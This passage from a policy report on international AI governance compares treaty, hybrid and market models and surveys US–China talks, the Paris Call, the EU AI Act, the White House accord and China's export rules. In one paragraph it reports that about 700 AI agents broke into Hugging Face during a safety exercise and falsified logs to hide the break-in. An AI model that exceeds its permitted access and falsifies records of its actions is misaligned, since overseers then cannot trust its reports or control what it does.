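| Control of physical assets | Partial, because outsiders can find the data centres but only roughly count the chips. *Medium* | None, because anyone can copy the file without trace. *High* | None, because the programs run on ordinary phones and rented servers. *High* |
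| Leading sector | Companies, which supply the money and most of the expertise. *High* | Companies, which publish the models for scattered and often anonymous users. *High* | Companies, which sell mainly to other companies and households. *High* |
| Shared interests | Weak, because the United States and China both fear accidents but each wants to lead. *Medium* | Weak, because both governments promote open models. *Medium* | Fairly strong, because sellers, buyers and insurers all want products that work. *Medium* |
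| Result | Hybrid governance now, with preparation for a treaty | Defences, and rules for other assets | Market-based governance, backed by ordinary law |

The three results differ in reliability because the procedure uses a different number of entries for each. For applications, it stops after the first question, so only the entry for breadth matters, which has about a 70 per cent chance of being right. For released open-weight models, it uses breadth, cost and control. If errors are independent, the chance that all three entries are right is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57 per cent. For frontier training, it uses all five entries, and the chance falls to 0.9³ × 0.7², or about 36 per cent.

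Some errors wouldn't change the recommendation, so the results are more reliable than these figures suggest. But the figures are a good reason to start governing frontier training with measures that stay useful if one entry is wrong. One such measure is testing models before release, which helps whether or not anyone can count chips.

### From the scores to a governance model

Frontier training needs international rules because one developer's lapse can harm people everywhere. Enforcing them looks possible because there are few developers to watch, but difficult because outsiders can't tell what the developers' chips are computing. Nearly all of these developers are in the United States or China, so both governments would have to pass laws that bind them.

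The answer to the fourth question rules out a treaty for now. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying of the AI race, "We must stay ahead", and Trump as saying that whoever wins it "wins". A government that believes this expects to gain far more from cheating than from restraint. That leaves a hybrid in which national laws require developers to accept testing, much of it done by outside specialists. Governments can begin with measures that need little trust, such as warning each other of accidents, and can fund research on counting chips in case they later want a treaty.

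The two governments may share a narrower interest. Xiao, Sun and colleagues argue in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that neither country gains if small groups acquire biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. In 1968 the superpowers had a similar interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. The two governments might therefore agree more easily to keep dangerous models from third parties than to limit each other's training. But China would have to stop its companies, which publish many of the strongest open models, from publishing the dangerous ones.

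Once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can get them back. Governments can still protect the computers that attackers target, screen orders for dangerous DNA and require companies that rent out large servers to know their customers. The entry applies only to models that are public. Before publication, the developer controls the weights, so the rules for frontier training can require it to test what a user could do with them after removing the safeguards.

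Contracts, liability and insurance can govern most applications, but not all. People whom a hiring program wrongly rejects are not its customers, and may never learn that software rejected them. Under the procedure's first question, such products go to a national regulator, even if the company selling them is small and the underlying model is old.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official talks between the US and China on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four people who were there, reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal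 for limits as a trap. Six months after the talks, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from July 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The Trump administration showed little interest in more talks until Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals led to discussions of an emergency channel. This partly supports Vermeer's suggestion that a serious incident might create a consensus on AI, although in this case a demonstration was enough to prompt the discussions without anyone being hurt.

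Before meeting Xi in Washington in late September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that there was no formal agreement on AI itself.

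The channel still needs a rule about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent entering computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

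The choice of threshold affects how often officials would use the channel. VOA describes how nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A similar break-in at a Chinese company would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would give officials practice, while a high one might leave the channel unused until people had already been hurt. Practice is valuable because, as Xiao and colleagues warn, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for an attack.

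Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a vaguer account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

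Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because nobody watching a missile launch can tell whether an officer considered the decision or just approved what the software proposed. Competition also continued alongside the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

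Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. Informal contacts go further. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the publication's essay contest, describes meetings between Chinese and American specialists that have been held since 2019 and have produced a shared glossary of AI terms. According to the essay, though, this work seldom reaches American policymakers. The glossary could still help officials who have to agree on what counts as an "incident".

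### Declarations without deadlines

Other governments have tried to agree on rules without waiting for the two leading countries. The G7 discussed AI in June 2026 but issued no joint declaration on it, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Macron presented his own declaration.

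The Paris Call on AI safety and security was signed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. It also lists four civil society groups. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which may explain most of the difference.

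The texts also differ on verification, which the Dutch and French versions include among the urgent tasks, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. The declaration is not binding, so the difference has no legal effect, but verification would be the hardest part of any treaty.

The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The last promise matters because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but did not say what anyone would do about it.

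The Paris Call sets no dates for any of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complains that the call lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar in Ottawa, does not object to the text but expects it to fail without regulators to follow up. This seems right, though several signatories already have a regulator because France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the European Union.

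The more serious weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Bessent did attend the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). When one lapse can be enough to cause the harm, a promise by some frontier developers protects people only from those developers' mistakes.

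On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He can convene governments but can't bind them. China might well support such a framework. At the Security Council in September 2025, it endorsed multilateral oversight, while the American representative rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus.

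A week after Guterres spoke, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
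- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied partly on a letter from AISI, which warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But G20 leaders decide by consensus, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

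The timetable is also slow. The Manchester summit is set for 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag holds, models that anyone can download will match today's best closed ones between about April and July 2027, months before the leaders meet. Burnham admits that the world can't wait for the summit. AISI's proposed technical standards, which it plans to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami, may do more good in the meantime, because companies can adopt them without a treaty.

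### Rules that carry penalties

The European Union has the strongest rules in force for frontier models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models there to document them. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 2,900 H100 chips a hundred days, must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's exemption for free open models does not cover these extra duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and to order it to withdraw a model.

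This is close to the hybrid the procedure recommends, because companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that outside experts drafted with industry's help. But the rules may not reach a developer that keeps its best model out of Europe and uses it only internally. The AI Act also regulates sensitive applications, such as hiring software, which fits the exception above. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for such applications from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

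The United States has no comparable federal law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the White House accord of 29 September, which calls for six companies to set up four layers of control. Staff monitor models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise. The accord's text allows that Congress might later make these steps law. Until then, the government can't fine a company or block a model for breaking the accord, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*.

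American states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic currently spends about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes, so the duty to disclose probably matters more than the fine. Federal agencies can also use their general powers. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies after a series of incidents involving AI agents, and plans to compel testimony.

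China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not access to it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

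The exemption makes sense for released models, since no licence can recall them. But under the final rules, even simplified licensing could give the Chinese government a formal chance to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. At present, the government appears more likely to use the rules to protect China's technological advantages than to limit what criminals can download.

| Arrangement | Governance model | What anyone can enforce |
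|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | International | Nothing, since either government can stay silent |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | International | Nothing, and there is no published text |
| Paris Call | Hybrid | Nothing until a signatory writes it into law |
| UN framework (called for) | International | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | International, with independent experts doing some of the checking | Nothing yet |
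| White House accord | Hybrid in form, close to market-based in practice | Only damage to a company's reputation |
| EU AI Act | Hybrid | Fines, and withdrawal of a model from the EU |
| American state laws | Hybrid | Fines in California, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| American chip export rules | Closest to hybrid, since exporters check their customers | Refusal of licences, and prosecution |
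| China's draft export controls | Closest to hybrid, since exporters register their technology | Refusal of licences, once the rules are final |

Every arrangement that carries penalties belongs to a single jurisdiction rather than to an agreement between governments. The American chip rules are a partial exception because they apply to data centres abroad, but they restrict customers of American technology, not American developers. Governments have therefore built parts of the recommended hybrid for frontier training. The most complete version is in Europe, where few of the leading developers are based.

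Governments also differ in their capacity to test AI. According to the Associated Press, the American body that tests AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. A federal law that gave it AISI's duties would also need to give it much more money.

Britain is the clearest example of the recommended approach to open-weight models. It plans to require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and its latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures apply regardless of which model an attacker used or who published it.

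### Four positions and the features they dispute

**Treaty limits on frontier training.** Al Ramiah and colleagues, who designed the "Compute Pause Button", want governments to be able to halt training everywhere. People who hold this position usually judge the risk to be broader than others do. If developers lost control of a very capable model, its owner would be among the victims. If that could happen, winning the race or cheating on a treaty would be worth little. AISI's warning about safety techniques gives this argument some support. The obvious objection is that a treaty needs signatories who believe the argument, and neither government behaves as if it does.

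**Restriction by a group of states.** One version keeps advanced chips from China so that American companies stay ahead. Bessent defends it by saying that Chinese models are dangerous and that American ones are the best protection against them. Trager's standards body and MacAskill's joint project are more cooperative. Both would reward countries that join and withhold hardware or trade from those that don't. All these versions depend on controlling chips for long enough to matter. Huawei's small output suggests this is possible, but the licensed sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China undermines the policy in practice. Chip controls may also damage the shared interests that a later treaty would need, since Chinese officials already suspect that American limits are a trap.

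Some middle-sized economies would rather build advanced AI than restrict it. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for such countries to develop frontier models together. They warn that countries without such models must otherwise choose "between dependence and weakness". A joint project could make these countries less dependent, but it would add another developer for any treaty to restrain.

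Supporters of **openness** fear control of AI by a few companies or governments more than misuse by many people, and they expect those behind the leaders to catch up regardless of the rules. AI Central argues that the White House accord describes controls the six signatories already have, and that smaller and open-weight developers would bear most of the cost if Congress made those controls compulsory. The U.S. and Chinese AI plans both call for open models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that the United States should support its own so that China does not gain influence by supplying everyone else.

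These are good arguments about who should be allowed to compete, and they apply to most models. They are weaker for a model that would help someone start an epidemic, because once it is released, its publisher cannot withdraw it if it proves more dangerous than expected. Supporters of openness could accept an exception for such models without giving up the rest of their case.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan urge reform of institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's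 performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

They disagree with treaty supporters mainly about how directly a capability turns into broad harm. A model that can break into an unprepared hospital is much less dangerous to one that installs fixes promptly and can work from paper records. This position also needs the least agreement between rivals, because each country can strengthen its own defences. Its weak point is speed. Hospitals change slowly, while AI is improving fastest on tasks with checkable results, which make up most of a cyberattack.

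| Position | Feature it judges differently | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits on training | Breadth of risk: losing control would harm the winner too | Safety methods that keep working as models become much more capable |
| Restriction by a group of states | Control of physical assets: chips can be withheld for years | A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips |
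| Openness | Breadth of risk: concentrated power is the wider danger | A mass-casualty attack that depended on an open-weight model |
| Societal resilience | Breadth of risk: preparation can keep harm narrow | Well-prepared organisations failing as often as unprepared ones |

Three of the four positions differ mainly on the breadth of risk, which is a reason to spend more on measuring harm than on refining estimates of training cost. Their predictions conflict more than their policies do. A government can strengthen hospitals while it negotiates a treaty, and few supporters of a treaty would object to better defences. The sharpest conflict is over publishing the weights of the strongest models, because publication can't be reversed.

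### Changes that would alter the choice

An assessor should decide in advance what would count as a change, because people tend to see a dramatic event as confirmation of what they already believed.

A frontier-level model trained on ordinary hardware would do the most to change the first column of scores. A reasonable test is whether a model trained on about 300 H100-class chips in a hundred days does as well on private tests as a closed model less than three months old. If one did, the entries for cost and control would both be wrong, and governments should move money from inspecting data centres to defences. A model that only imitates a more expensive one would not count, because its maker would still depend on another developer's large training run, which governments could find.

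A serious incident could change the entry for shared interests, but only if the rivals agree about what happened. Deaths alone might make things worse if each government blamed the other. Better signs of shared interests would be both governments publishing the same explanation of the cause, or one of them using the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies. Such facts can emerge slowly, and Britain still doesn't know who attacked its Department for Work and Pensions in November.

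A successful trial of chip monitoring would improve AI's rating for control of physical assets and make a treaty more attractive. For example, the United States and China could each open one data centre and hide a run of 10²⁶ operations in it. For the trial to succeed, the inspectors would have to find the run before it finished, and the host would have to be satisfied that they had learned nothing else of value.

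The earlier formula shows why fast detection matters. Suppose again that restraint is worth 6 a year, an unrestrained race is worth 2, and each year counts for nine-tenths of the one before. If cheating goes unnoticed for 21 months, the shortest gap between shipment and indictment in the Lui case, the agreement holds only while cheating is worth less than about 26 a year, roughly four times as much as restraint. If inspectors catch it within 100 days, the agreement holds until cheating is worth about 143 a year, or 24 times as much as restraint. Faster detection would not deter a government that thinks winning is worth almost anything.

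Changes in law and ownership could matter as much as technical ones. If a government took over a leading developer, the entry for the leading sector would change, and that government could make promises about training without first regulating a company. If China's final export rules let officials refuse to license the publication of dangerous models, and officials used that power, an agreement to keep such models from third parties would become much more plausible.

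For ordinary applications, the sign to watch is whether insurers will cover them. If insurers stopped covering routine business software because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, customers could no longer rely on collecting damages. A national regulator would then have to set minimum standards for the models those applications depend on.
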